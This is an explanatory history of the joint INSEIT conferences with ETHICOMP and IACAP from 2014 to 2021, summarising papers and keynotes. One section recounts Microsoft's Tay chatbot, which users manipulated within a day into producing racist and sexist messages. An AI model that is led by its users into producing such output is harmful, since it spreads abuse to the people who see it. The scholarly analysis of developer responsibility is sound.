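# The joint conferences of INSEIT with ETHICOMP and IACAP, 2014 to 2021

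## What are INSEIT, ETHICOMP and IACAP, and how do they differ?

The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) is a scholarly society for computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that computing raises, such as privacy, professional conduct and responsibility. It organises the conference series Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE). Between 2014 and 2021, INSEIT held four of these conferences jointly. Two were with ETHICOMP, a conference series on the ethical and social effects of computing, and two were with the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), which covers the philosophy of computing as a whole. All four appear in *CEPE Conferences*, INSEIT's list of its meetings.

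| Year | Place | Partner | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Paris | ETHICOMP | CEPE: "Well-Being, Flourishing, and ICTs"; ETHICOMP: "Liberty and Security in an Age of ICTs" |
| 2015 | Newark, Delaware | IACAP | Philosophy and ethics of information technology, computing and AI |
| 2017 | Turin | ETHICOMP | "Values in Emerging Science and Technology" |
| 2021 | Hamburg (online) | IACAP | "The Philosophy and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" |

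ICT stands for information and communication technology. Paris has two themes because each series chose its own. CEPE's appears in the Society for the Philosophy of Information's *CEPE 2014* (2013) and ETHICOMP's in LINGUIST List's *Appel*. The Turin theme comes from the CEPE/ETHICOMP call for papers and the Hamburg theme from Universität Hamburg's *CEPE/IACAP 2021* (2021). The Delaware entry paraphrases the subject given in IACAP's announcement.

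### INSEIT

INSEIT grew out of a conference series, CEPE, and a journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*. According to INSEIT's *History*, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven founded both. CEPE began in 1997. The journal's planners met a representative of the publisher Kluwer in the summer of 1998, during a conference that the philosopher James Moor chaired at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The first issue came out in 1999.

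The journal opened with an editorial by van den Hoven, Lucas Introna, Deborah Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum, which Tripathi (2000), in *14.0541 ethics & IT; children teaching IT*, passed on to a mailing list for humanities scholars. The editors wrote that there were plenty of journals on information technology, but none dealt explicitly with its ethical side. They also described a disagreement about whether computer ethics has a subject of its own. Some people held that ethics concerns human conduct, so the technology makes no difference to it, while others thought computers change the world so deeply that the moral problems are new. The editors declined to take a side and offered the journal as a place to argue the question. Their first issue included papers that suited each view. Luciano Floridi argued that the problems of computing strain the standard ethical theories, and proposed an "information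 ethics" in which information has moral worth in its own right. Bernard Gert applied a system of common morality, which he had worked out for life in general, to the question of copying software for a friend.

The idea of a society came up alongside the journal. Van den Hoven, Johnson and a few others proposed one at the CEPE conference at the London School of Economics in December 1998, and planned to settle its name and charter at CEPE 2000. That meeting approved the plan in a vote open to everyone present. Elections followed that autumn, and INSEIT formally began on 1 January 2001 with its first board and Johnson as president. In February Johnson appointed Richard Spinello and Herman Tavani as co-directors.

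INSEIT's own pages give different venues for the vote. The *History* puts CEPE 2000 at Dartmouth in July, while the list of conferences puts it at Boston College on 25–27 June. The articles of the society's bylaws name no venue. Dartmouth is more likely. The list contains other mistakes, such as dating the 2019 conference to May 2017, and it also places the 2003 conference at Boston College in late June, so the entry for 2000 may have been copied from that one by mistake. The *History* also gives two different years for the meeting about the journal, but it mentions Dartmouth as part of the plan that van den Hoven, Johnson and the others made in London.

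INSEIT's *Bylaws of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology* set up a membership society. Anyone interested in the field may join, and members pay annual dues. Only members can vote or hold office, and they elect the president and five board members by postal ballot. In 2008 the board created the Weizenbaum Award, which goes every two years to someone who has contributed to information and computer ethics. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work in the 1970s helped to shape the field (INSEIT, 2008).

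### ETHICOMP

ETHICOMP is two years older than CEPE. The first conference ran from 28 to 30 March 1995 at De Montfort University in Leicester, England, and was to pay particular attention to uses of the Internet, according to a notice in Times Higher Education. It also launched the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, whose director was Simon Rogerson. ETHICOMP had a practical bent from the start. In Times Higher Education's *Companies offered ethics advice* (1995), Rogerson recommended that organisations undertake "some sort of ethical audit", and the new centre offered to help companies develop their information systems responsibly. Delegates from 14 countries agreed in principle to build a worldwide network of such centres. Rogerson was working on the network with the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum.

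ETHICOMP's *The Conference* names Bynum and Rogerson as founders and joint directors of the series. Rogerson had been a software developer and manager in industry before he moved to a university in 1983, and he kept up links with business and professional bodies, according to INSEIT's *Rogerson Simon*. In October 1994, a few months before the first conference, he started a module on computer ethics, which De Montfort University's *Papers of Simon Rogerson Emeritus Professor of Computer Ethics* describes as the first ethics module in its School of Computing Sciences. In 1998 he became Europe's first professor of computer ethics.

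Bynum had a doctorate in philosophy and ran the Research Center on Computing and Society at Southern Connecticut State University. According to NCSCE's *Computer Ethics*, he has chaired the professional ethics committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, and the American Philosophical Association's committee on computers. His campus hosted a National Conference on Computing and Values in August 1991, with six tracks on privacy, computer crime, software ownership, access to computers, campus policy and teaching. Bynum, Maner and Fodor edited *Teaching Computer Ethics*, the proceedings of the teaching track. Rogerson brought ties to industry and the computing profession, while Bynum brought training in philosophy and a network among American philosophers and computer scientists.

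ETHICOMP has a steering committee rather than a membership society. Under its *terms of reference* (2015), the committee includes past and future organisers, conference chairs and nine elected members. The elected members serve for three conferences, and a third of them step down at each one. The terms don't mention dues or a register of members. The nine come from "the ETHICOMP community", a loosely defined group that Stahl and Ess (2015), in *20 years of ETHICOMP*, describe as the people who write, present, review and read the papers, many of whom return year after year. According to the Society for the Philosophy of Information's *CFP* (2013), there had been twelve conferences and more than 900 papers since 1995.

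### IACAP

IACAP has the longest history of the three and began with teaching rather than ethics. In the 1970s the philosopher Patrick Suppes had a computer program, VALID, for teaching logic. When personal computers arrived in the early 1980s, other philosophers became interested in how such programs could help their classes. They held sessions on them at a workshop in Toledo, Ohio, in 1984 and a panel comparing logic programs at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1985. On 22–23 March 1986 they held a conference of their own at Cleveland State University, a "nuts and bolts" workshop for people who wrote teaching software.

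According to IACAP's *History*, philosophers were also starting to use computers in their research, and the yearly Computing and Philosophy (CAP) conferences widened to cover the whole "computational turn", meaning the growing use of computers, and of ideas from computing, throughout philosophy. Robert Cavalier of Carnegie Mellon University ran the conferences for years before they had a formal organisation. The association's constitution dates from 2004. Since 2011 IACAP has held one conference a year instead of several regional ones, usually alternating between Europe and North America.

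Robin Hill of the University of Wyoming looked through old conference programmes and found logic, the principles of software and knowledge representation (ways of writing down facts so that a program can reason with them) among the early subjects. Neural networks and language processing came later, and social and ethical questions appeared alongside these technical subjects. For one day in August 2000, IACAP's *CAP 2000 at Carnegie Mellon University* lists a talk by the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon on a computer tutor for logic, followed by a talk on models from game theory and a panel on the state of computer ethics.

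### Scope

The CEPE/ETHICOMP call for Turin, issued by the organisers of both conferences, describes ETHICOMP as covering the "philosophical, professional, and practical aspects" of computer ethics, and CEPE as "more narrowly focused" on the philosophical ones. IACAP covers a wider range of subjects than either. The IACAP mission statement includes every aspect of the computational turn, and lists computer ethics as one of fourteen topics, alongside artificial intelligence, logic, metaphysics and virtual reality. The later list in IACAP's *About us* omits distance education and electronic publishing, and has three separate entries that name AI, one on its ethics, one on its philosophy and one on the questions it raises about knowledge.

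Suppose a bank lets a program decide who gets a loan, and the program turns down an applicant with a steady income. A typical ETHICOMP paper would be about the people who built and bought the program, covering questions such as how they should have tested it, what the bank ought to tell the applicant, and whether a professional code obliged a developer with doubts to speak up. A CEPE paper might be about whether it is unjust to judge a person by the repayment records of strangers who resemble them, or who is responsible for a refusal that no employee made. Both papers would also fit at IACAP, as would a paper with no ethics in it, on whether a program can have reasons for a decision or what would count as an explanation of its output.

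CEPE is narrow in the kinds of question it covers, but not in the technologies. INSEIT's bylaws commit the society to "normative issues", meaning what people ought to do, but apply this to everything from the design of a system to the political institutions that grow up around it. Stahl and Ess even describe CEPE and IACAP as covering a wider range of topics, including AI and social robots, and ETHICOMP as more sharply focused because it emphasizes the duties of computer professionals. The Turin call gives the opposite description. The two are compatible if ETHICOMP is open to a wider range of people and kinds of work, while CEPE applies philosophy to a wider range of subjects.

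According to Stahl and Ess, INSEIT draws mainly on philosophers and computer scientists in universities, while ETHICOMP deliberately invites people who design, build and maintain systems for a living. They call this ETHICOMP's most important contribution. Both had chaired ETHICOMP conferences, so they write as insiders, and they do not say how many practitioners attended. They also concede that people may disagree about how much practical change the community has brought about. In the same anniversary issue, Rogerson wrote more bluntly that many of the questions from 1995 were still under discussion twenty years later, which he took as a lack of progress.

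The papers also do not always fit these descriptions. That 2015 issue included an Australian study of why people in information technology behave unethically, which is what one would expect of ETHICOMP. But it also included an essay by Soraj Hongladarom on the ethics and metaphysics of linking human brains directly by computer, which would have suited CEPE or IACAP.

### Founders in common

The lines are blurred partly because some of the same people built all three communities. Bynum, who co-founded ETHICOMP, was one of IACAP's ten founding members, and INSEIT's *Bynum Terrell Ward* lists him as a member of INSEIT. Rogerson also belongs to INSEIT. Moor was another founding member of IACAP, as INSEIT's *Moor James* mentions, and was president of INSEIT from 2004 to 2007. His keynote at ETHICOMP's 1996 conference in Madrid became the paper *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer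 Ethics*. Charles Ess, who co-wrote the anniversary article on ETHICOMP, was also a founding member of IACAP and was president of INSEIT from 2012 to 2015.

The computer ethics panel at the CAP conference of August 2000 shows how small the circle was. Bynum chaired it, and the speakers were Johnson, Moor, Tavani and the Australian philosopher John Weckert. The vote to create INSEIT had taken place only weeks earlier. INSEIT's *Executive Board* lists Johnson, Moor and Tavani as its first three presidents, in that order.

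The leaderships of the three organisations overlapped only partly, however. None of van den Hoven, Johnson and Rogerson was a founding member of IACAP, and seven of IACAP's ten founders do not appear as founders of ETHICOMP or presidents of INSEIT. The overlap among ordinary participants is harder to measure. The Turin call mentions a considerable overlap between the CEPE and ETHICOMP communities, and Stahl and Ess write that many people take part in all three, but neither source gives a figure. INSEIT's 2008 newsletter announced that the society's next meeting would take place at ETHICOMP in Italy that September. Ess was INSEIT's president when the joint conferences began in 2014, and he was still in office for the first one with IACAP.

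## What did INSEIT and ETHICOMP do together in Paris in 2014 and Turin in 2017?

In Paris, INSEIT and ETHICOMP ran two consecutive conferences that shared one day. In Turin three years later, they ran a single conference with one call for papers and one programme.

### Paris, June 2014

CEPE met from Monday 23 to Wednesday 25 June 2014, and ETHICOMP from that Wednesday to Friday 27 June. Both met at the Cordeliers, a former convent in the Latin Quarter that is now part of a university campus. CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of research in digital science and technology, hosted them. One committee organised both meetings. Its members included Ess, Elizabeth Buchanan, who was INSEIT's executive director, and Bernd Stahl, who chaired ETHICOMP's steering committee. The conferences had the same deadlines but separate pages for submitting abstracts.

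LINGUIST List published the two calls for papers in one message in October 2013. CEPE's organisers began with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* considered the uses of computers in terms of human well-being. They thought that computer networks were making people's sense of themselves depend more on their relations with others. Virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with good character and the good life, starts from much the same idea of the self. ETHICOMP's organisers began with the news, above all the scandal over surveillance by the US National Security Agency. They wanted papers on government, business, education and new technologies, and they welcomed case studies. CEPE's call was more theoretical and ETHICOMP's more practical, but CEPE's also mentioned the surveillance scandal and listed cyber-warfare and robots among its subjects.

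The shared Wednesday was about gender and technology, and ACM's Special Interest Group on Computers and Society (SIGCAS) co-sponsored it. Both calls give the date as 25 July, which must be a slip for 25 June. ETHICOMP's call also wrongly expands CEPE, its partner's name, as "Computer Ethics: Professional Enquiries".

The two series were held separately in 2015, when CEPE joined IACAP in Delaware and ETHICOMP returned to De Montfort University. In March of that year, before the Delaware conference, INSEIT was already looking for someone to host a joint conference with ETHICOMP in 2017.

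### Turin, June 2017

The organisers wrote in the Ethicomp/CEPE *Call for Papers* that they were joining because the two communities overlapped. Richard Volkman, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, chaired the conference for ETHICOMP. Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, chaired it for CEPE, with Maria Bottis of the Ionian University in Corfu as co-chair.

The programme consisted of tracks, each with its own subject and chair. *Ethicomp/CEPE 2017 Call for Tracks* (Volkman, 2016) invited members of both communities to propose them. ETHICOMP's steering committee made the final choice, based partly on whether a subject would draw submissions, an audience and people new to the conference. Authors then submitted extended abstracts of 1,000 to 1,500 words with their names removed, and at least two reviewers were to read each one.

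There were thirteen tracks. Some covered familiar subjects, such as law, digital health, cybercrime and responsible research, and there was an open track for anything that fitted nowhere else. Others were more unusual. The track on fiction in professional ethics included short stories, one of which recast Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, as a programmer and robot designer. The track on "cyborg ethics" included studies from Japan, Spain, Mexico and Chile on what people think about putting devices inside the body. A track on online infidelity seems not to have gone ahead, as no title in the final programme mentions the subject.

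The conference ran from 5 to 8 June, mostly in three rooms at once. The programme contains 79 individual papers, excluding a short introduction to one track and the plenary on ACM's code of ethics. Fourteen of the 79 have titles that name AI, algorithms, robots, autonomous systems, artificial agents or a particular AI system, including one on lethal autonomous weapons and one on HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Titles are only a rough guide to a paper's subject. "Who will rule the world in the future?" is not among the fourteen, but predicts in its abstract that computers will "very soon" surpass the human brain.

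Horizon CDT's *ETHICOMP/CEPE 2017* (2017), an attendee's account, notes that AI and algorithms were "hot topics" in Turin, as at other conferences that year. Most of the programme covered other subjects, including privacy, video games, smart cities, teaching and the Volkswagen emissions fraud.

The single programme also put very different kinds of work side by side. CEPE/ETHICOMP's *Program for Thursday, June 8th* (2017), for example, lists two talks at 10 a.m. One reported a survey of 230 students in Chile, who were much more willing to wear a device than to have one implanted. The other drew on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that can give its user any experience. Its author argued that virtual reality rarely competes with the real activity, since people who play a virtual archery game usually give up another computer game to do so, not archery itself.

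Each partner had its own keynote. The data scientist Ciro Cattuto gave the host's keynote on the Monday. Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of intelligent machines, gave ETHICOMP's on the Tuesday, and Herman Tavani gave CEPE's on the Wednesday. According to Horizon CDT, Tavani surveyed how computer ethics had changed and wanted the field to return to formal logic and the careful analysis of arguments. On the last day James Moor received INSEIT's Weizenbaum Award and spoke about the challenges AI poses for the future of computer ethics.

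### Who was to blame for Tay?

Three of the Turin papers deal with what people owe one another when a machine's behaviour is hard to foresee or explain. The first is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to pick up human habits of speech. Within a day Tay was producing racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users.

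Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, put more of the blame on the developers. They distinguish ordinary software from "learning software", which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers test ordinary software against a specification before releasing it. The code then stays the same, so when something goes wrong, someone who understands it can find the cause and fix it. Learning software keeps changing after release. It typically contains a neural network, and even a competent developer may be unable to connect what the software does to anything specific inside it.

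In its defence, Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, tested the bot with varied groups of users, run stress tests, and acted quickly once things went wrong. The three authors reply that the developers may not have foreseen this attack, but they should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They had been giving similar warnings since 2008, and in 2011 they wrote that they would rather artificial agents were "boringly predictable". They also object that Tay's profile picture showed a young woman, while users had to make an effort to find the text that identified Tay as a bot.

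They ask four things of anyone whose software learns from the public:

- to control what the software learns from at first, with volunteers instead of passers-by;
- to accept stronger regulation, including something like the boards that review university experiments on people;
- to be open about what they do not know about the system;
- to test and filter more, and wait longer before release, than they would with other software.

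The case for review boards is based on consent. The paper compares Tay with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to tell a white lorry from the sky. Although the autopilot was not learning software, the man in the Tesla had chosen to take part in an experiment. The lorry driver had not, and neither had the people who came across Tay's messages on Twitter.

Some of the paper's practical advice is weaker. The paper says that human monitoring would have kept every offensive message from the public, but somebody would have to approve each message before it went out. That would be slow and expensive for a bot meant to chat with crowds of people, and the paper doesn't discuss the cost. It also recommends the example of Candid, a social network whose software learned to judge users' posts and held back the worst ones. According to the paper, such software could learn as much about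 conversation as Tay with far less risk. This is doubtful, because a program that only sorts messages can't find out how people would respond to messages of its own.

Developers of today's large chatbots generally train the model before release, and the model does not change during a conversation. Users therefore cannot corrupt it the way they corrupted Tay. Such a chatbot also falls outside the paper's definition of learning software, even though its developers still cannot fully explain or predict what it will do. The paper's concerns about opaque networks therefore apply to more software than its definition covers.

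ACM's *Computers and Society* published the paper in September 2017, with the names in the order Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017). *ORBIT Journal* published it again in October.

### Would transparency make algorithms accountable?

When a program helps to decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs or whom the tax office inspects, the people affected rarely learn how it works. The obvious remedy is to publish everything. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, Paul de Laat (2017) of the University of Groningen starts from this remedy and then considers possible objections to it.

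For simple rankings, he finds that nothing does. If a website reveals how it scores hotels, their owners will clean the rooms more thoroughly, which is what guests want. Predictive models are different, because they rely on signs of the thing they predict. If a bank's model counts credit card use against applicants, anyone who knows this can give up their cards and look like a safer customer without being more likely to repay.

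De Laat weighs four objections, one of which is that people will game the system. He accepts that it has force. Modellers could use only signs that nobody can fake, or build models that adapt to cheating, but he thinks the second approach is mostly a promise for the future. Until then, he thinks the public should not see the details. A related danger is stigma, because a published model that treats race as a sign of risk may deepen readers' prejudice.

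The privacy objection is that if anyone could inspect the data used to build the model, it would soon leak and be used for other purposes. De Laat would let people see their own entries and let only official overseers see the rest.

Companies also object that openness would help their competitors. De Laat finds this less convincing, since firms that publish their software's code have prospered. But he acknowledges that most companies disagree, and he proposes a compromise in which overseers inspect the algorithms and keep them secret.

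The last objection is that publishing a model may explain nothing. A single decision tree is easy to follow because it is a series of questions that lead to an answer. Many newer methods combine the results of up to hundreds of trees, so no single tree explains the result. Neural networks are no easier to understand. De Laat describes two ways to address this. Researchers can measure how much each piece of information influenced a finished model's output, or they can use only models that people can understand from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke. He would choose understandable models even if they were somewhat less accurate.

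He concludes that oversight bodies should see everything, people affected by a decision should get a full explanation of it, and the general public should not normally see the workings. This goes further than his abstract in CEPE/ETHICOMP's *Program for Monday, June 5th* (2017), which advised against full public access without saying who should have access instead. The conference version appeared in September 2017 as *Big data and algorithmic decision-making* (2017), and the later version appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that November.

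De Laat's answer to gaming is persuasive for signs that an applicant can easily fake, but less so for traits such as age, which an applicant cannot change. A larger problem is that he says little about who would check the overseers' work. If they work in secret, the public has to trust them much as it now has to trust the bank. He treats the arrangement as provisional and would open the algorithms to everyone once they were robust and easy to understand. But algorithms have since become harder to understand. Large language models are neural networks far bigger than those of 2017, and nobody can turn one into a short list of rules. De Laat wrote another paper for the Hamburg conference in 2021.

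### Can a company belong to nobody?

In the third paper, *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and four colleagues (2017) asked whether somebody could set up a company, put a computer program in charge of it and then leave. The law does not treat a program as a person, so a program cannot own property or make a contract, but a company can do both. The paper came out of a workshop in Munich in July 2016, and Thomas Burri had already summarised it on an Oxford law blog in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

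In the United States, they thought, the answer was probably yes. Shawn Bayern had worked out the steps earlier. One person founds a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program decides. The founder transfers the necessary equipment to the company and then resigns as its only member. The company then has no human members but can still own things, make contracts, sue and be sued. The paper's examples are an online storage service that takes payments and rents space from larger providers, and an archive that a wealthy founder wants to preserve forever without having to trust human managers.

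They then looked for an equivalent in three other countries, and found that the law there leaves more room for people.

| Country | Most promising legal form | Who would still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Limited liability company | Nobody, once the founder has left |
| Germany | Limited liability company (GmbH) | A human director; on the prevailing view, a company without members can exist only until it is dissolved |
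| Switzerland | Foundation | At least three human trustees, under permanent government supervision |
| United Kingdom | Limited liability partnership | Two members, which may themselves be companies |

German lawyers have argued about companies without members since 1915. One of the main objections is that such a company has nobody to make its decisions. One reply is that a program could make them. In Britain, both members of a partnership might resign at the same time and leave the program in charge, but any creditor could then ask a court to wind the partnership up. The more stable British version keeps two companies as members. If those are British companies, however, each must have at least one human director, so people are still involved indirectly.

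The paper therefore makes a strong case for the United States and a qualified one for the other countries. Even the American case depends on interpreting statutes that, as the paper admits, were often not written with such a company in mind. The paper also leaves open whether the company would have constitutional rights. A court might grant these to any legal person, refuse them where no human beings are behind the company, or protect its property but not its freedom to influence elections.

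The authors took no position on whether companies like this would be a good thing. In their Turin abstract, they hoped to help both the people who want to create them and the policymakers who want to stop them. Bayern has since become more doubtful that anyone could stop them. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that such companies are already possible and that regulators would find them very hard to prevent, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up. On this view, the stricter rules in Germany or Switzerland may not matter much if a founder can register the company elsewhere. Bayern opens *Autonomous Organizations* with the question of whether a robot can buy a house. He grants that formally it cannot, but thinks that lawyers who leave it at that are wrong in practice.

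### The ACM code of ethics

The last session in Turin was a plenary called "Dynamic Technology Challenges Static Codes of Ethics". It was about ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which sets out what the association expects of people who work in computing. The Tay paper had cited the code's requirement to evaluate computer systems and their risks thoroughly, but the version then in force dated from 1992, long before anyone could release a chatbot on social media.

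According to the abstract in CEPE/ETHICOMP's programme, the speakers explained how the revision worked and the changes they proposed. They also discussed suggestions already made about the first draft and asked the Turin audience for more. ACM adopted the new code in 2018. The programme does not record what the audience said, so there is no basis for crediting the session with any particular change.

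### CEPE and ETHICOMP since Turin

The Turin conference was the last that the two series held together. CEPE met with IACAP again in 2021, and in May 2023 it held a two-day online conference on human-AI interaction. The second day's schedule included an early session timed for people in Korea, Australia and New Zealand (CEPE, 2023). In September 2025 CEPE and ETHICOMP held their conferences a week apart, in Rome and Lisbon.

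CEPE and ETHICOMP will again hold separate conferences in 2027. CEPE will meet in Finland on 26–28 May, with the theme "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence" (University of Turku, *CEPE 2027*). ETHICOMP will meet in the Netherlands on 2–4 June, under the title "Tech Shaping Lives" (Maastricht University, *ETHICOMP 2027*). Submissions to CEPE are due by 31 December 2026 (University of Turku, *Call for Papers*).

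INSEIT and ETHICOMP still have people in common. Kai Kimppa of the University of Turku, who ran the fiction track in Turin, is chairing CEPE 2027. Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa's *ETHICOMP 2025* lists him and Volkman on ETHICOMP's steering committee, and ETHICOMP lists him on its programme committee for 2027. Katleen Gabriels, a member of INSEIT's board, is directing ETHICOMP 2027 with Dani Shanley. The conferences' subjects have also moved closer together. AI is the theme of CEPE 2027, and the organisers in Lisbon put the ethics of AI first in their description of ETHICOMP 2025.

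The announcements for 2027 give no reason for meeting separately. CEPE now meets every two years and ETHICOMP about every 18 months, whereas in 2017 both met every 18 months. The different schedules would make it harder to combine the conferences every time, but they do not explain why the two were separate in 2025 and 2027, when their dates nearly coincided.

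## How did INSEIT and IACAP come to hold joint conferences in 2015 and 2021?

INSEIT and IACAP held their first joint conference at the University of Delaware in June 2015 and their second in July 2021, which Hamburg hosted online. In the call for the Delaware meeting, IACAP wrote that the philosophical and ethical problems of computing were becoming more complex and more connected, so studying them required several disciplines. A joint meeting would let members of both societies exchange ideas. The societies were already close, since Ess, then INSEIT's president, was a founding member of IACAP.

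### Delaware, June 2015

Thomas Powers, a philosopher who directed the university's Center for Science, Ethics and Public Policy, hosted the conference from 22 to 25 June. The organisers planned a single main track, plus member-run symposia on narrower subjects. Unlike the parallel sessions in Turin, a single track lets a logician and a privacy specialist hear each other's papers. The suggested topics ranged from the metaphysics of computing to automated warfare, and authors could submit abstracts of up to 3,000 words, twice the limit for Turin.

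Both societies supplied members of the programme committee. IACAP's conference page lists 25 people, including IACAP's president, Mariarosaria Taddeo; INSEIT's former presidents Moor and Tavani; and Judith Simon, who later organised the Hamburg conference. Members of either society paid a reduced fee of $200, and students paid $15.

The University of Delaware's news report *Robots, computers, humans* (2015) focuses on a session called "Sex, Virtue and Robots". John Sullins of Sonoma State University showed a video about RealDoll, a life-size sex doll. Its makers were trying to add AI to it and hoped for an emotional bond between owner and machine. Ess objected that a robot can only imitate love and that its apparent affection is a trick. Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University asked whether such robots would make it harder for people to have mature relationships and to develop virtues such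 as empathy and patience. Ess granted that the robots might also do some good, for example by replacing the exploitation of sex workers.

Ess's objection is weaker when the owner knows that the robot feels nothing, because that owner is not deceived in the ordinary sense. Vallor's worry still applies, because owners don't practice patience with a partner that never tries it. Psychologists would have to determine whether owners become less patient with people, and the university's report mentions no studies of this.

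Deborah Johnson, INSEIT's first president, gave a keynote on big data. She discussed research in which Facebook and Cornell University scientists manipulated users' emotions and analysed the results. She was also concerned about marketing that predicts what people will do from their past behaviour without asking them what they want, and called for social media companies to be more accountable to the public.

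Selected papers came out in October 2017 in *Philosophy and Computing*, a Springer volume edited by Powers (2017). The call had announced a volume in Springer's Synthese Library, but the book appeared in another of the publisher's series, Philosophical Studies. The book's eleven essays cover far more than the ethical questions in the university's news report. Michael Rescorla wrote about levels of explanation in computing, and William Rapaport about how computing relates to the world. Another essay is about software errors as a limit on what scientists can find out. Vallor wrote about AI and the automation of wisdom, and Don Howard and Ioan Muntean about machines as moral agents. The book ends with two essays on big data, one by Soraj Hongladarom on the metaphysics of the self and one by Frances Grodzinsky on the virtues.

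### Planning for Hamburg

Judith Simon's research group on ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg's Department of Informatics organised the 2021 conference. The organisers referred to a "tradition of joint conferences" between CEPE and IACAP, although there had been only one before, in 2015.

The organisers chose the theme "The Philosophy and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" and argued for it in the University of Hamburg's *Call for Abstracts*. Their argument depends on a distinction between strong AI, which usually means a machine with a mind or with general intelligence like a person's, and weak AI, which means software for particular tasks. They thought that debates about strong AI tended to swing between utopia and nightmare, while weak AI raised "more mundane, yet more pressing" questions about such things as facial recognition, crime prediction and faked videos.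 They also mentioned the apps governments were using to trace Covid-19 infections, which raised issues of privacy, discrimination and personal freedom all at once.

This was a sensible priority in 2020, when most AI in use did one job. The distinction is harder to draw now that a single language model can write software, answer medical questions and screen job applications. The organisers did not enforce the priority strictly. They welcomed papers on other subjects in computer ethics and the philosophy of computing, and the first session included a talk on whether AI threatens human existence.

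As in Turin, reviewers judged extended abstracts without seeing the authors' names. People could also propose symposia, normally lasting 90 minutes. After acceptance, authors needed to write a full paper of 5,000 to 7,000 words only if they wanted to compete for a best paper award or have the organisers consider it for a journal. This suited a conference of philosophers and computer scientists, because people could present unfinished work without committing to publish it there.

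There were two best paper awards, one open to everyone and one for graduate students, who could compete for both. Graduate students and junior academics could also ask for a mentor to discuss their research with. The final programme included four hours for mentoring, two in the morning and two in the evening.

### The move online

In the first version of the call, which IACAP also published, the deadline was 1 October 2020 and participants were to pay a fee. The organisers then extended the deadline to 15 November and, with the Covid-19 pandemic continuing, moved the whole conference to Zoom. IACAP had held no conference in 2020.

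Speakers had 15 minutes each, followed by about ten minutes of discussion. On most days the sessions began at noon in Hamburg, which was six in the morning in New York and six in the evening in Hong Kong. All four papers from Californian universities were in the slot at 4:15 p.m. Hamburg time, which was 7:15 a.m. in California. The organisers opened online rooms before and after the sessions for people to meet over coffee or other drinks.

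Attendance was free because setting up a payment system would have cost more than it was worth, according to the University of Hamburg's *CEPE/IACAP Joint Conference 2021* (2021). INSEIT, IACAP and Simon's chair at the university covered the costs. They invited people to donate the price of a year's membership, which was $60 for INSEIT and $30 for IACAP.

On 10 June 2021, the organisers expected 91 papers, 5 panels and 31 sessions, and more than 170 contributors had registered. The final programme, dated 9 July, has the same number of sessions and panels but 87 papers. It marks one presentation as cancelled and two papers as withdrawn, which accounts for three of the four missing papers. These figures exclude people who came only to listen.

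### How the awards fitted in

INSEIT and IACAP kept their own awards and gave each winner a keynote at the joint conference. IACAP gives the Covey Award to senior scholars and the Simon Award to people within roughly ten years of their doctorate. INSEIT's rules require it to present the Weizenbaum Award at a CEPE conference. The winner must be a member of INSEIT and receives $500 (INSEIT, *Weizenbaum Award*).

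In Hamburg, IACAP gave the Covey Award to Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech and the Simon Award to Carissa Véliz of the University of Oxford. INSEIT gave the Weizenbaum Award to Rafael Capurro, a professor emeritus at Stuttgart Media University. Steve McKinlay, IACAP's executive director, made speeches in honour of Nissenbaum and Véliz before they spoke, and Maria Bottis, an INSEIT officer, did the same for Capurro. McKinlay and INSEIT's president, Keith Miller, opened and closed the conference with Simon.

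The winners also show how much the two societies' interests overlap. At Delaware, IACAP had given its awards to Rapaport and Rescorla, who work on the theory of computation and the mind. Both of its 2021 winners worked on privacy, and Nissenbaum had helped write the opening editorial of *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal from which INSEIT partly grew. Some people have won both the Covey and Weizenbaum awards, including Luciano Floridi (Covey in 2012, Weizenbaum in 2013) and Johnson (Weizenbaum in 2015, Covey in 2018), according to the encyclopedia article *Weizenbaum Award* and IACAP's *2026 Simon Award Winner* (2026).

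The other two keynote speakers were Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science at the University of Exeter, and Linnet Taylor, who studies the governance of data at Tilburg University. The host university recorded all five keynotes and listed them in its public lecture series, "Taming the Machines".

### Leonelli and Capurro on technical solutions

In *Pandemic Data Science*, Leonelli (2021) asked what the pandemic had taught people about data science and AI. She argued that data scientists must take time to work out how others might use their work, and to question those uses. For an infection-tracing app, this might mean finding out who has no smartphone, who cannot afford to stay home after a warning, and what else a government could do with the data.

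Leonelli thought that the speed of research in the pandemic made such scrutiny more necessary, despite the obvious objection that an emergency leaves no time for it, and that the successes and failures of that research supported her. She held that research is scientifically sound and useful to society only if it takes ethics seriously and involves people from outside the discipline, and she criticised an "obsession" with automated technical fixes. Her argument is most convincing for tools that depend on public cooperation, since an accurate app does little good if people distrust it. It applies less clearly to a program that helps a laboratory search for drugs, where a technical improvement may be most of what is needed.

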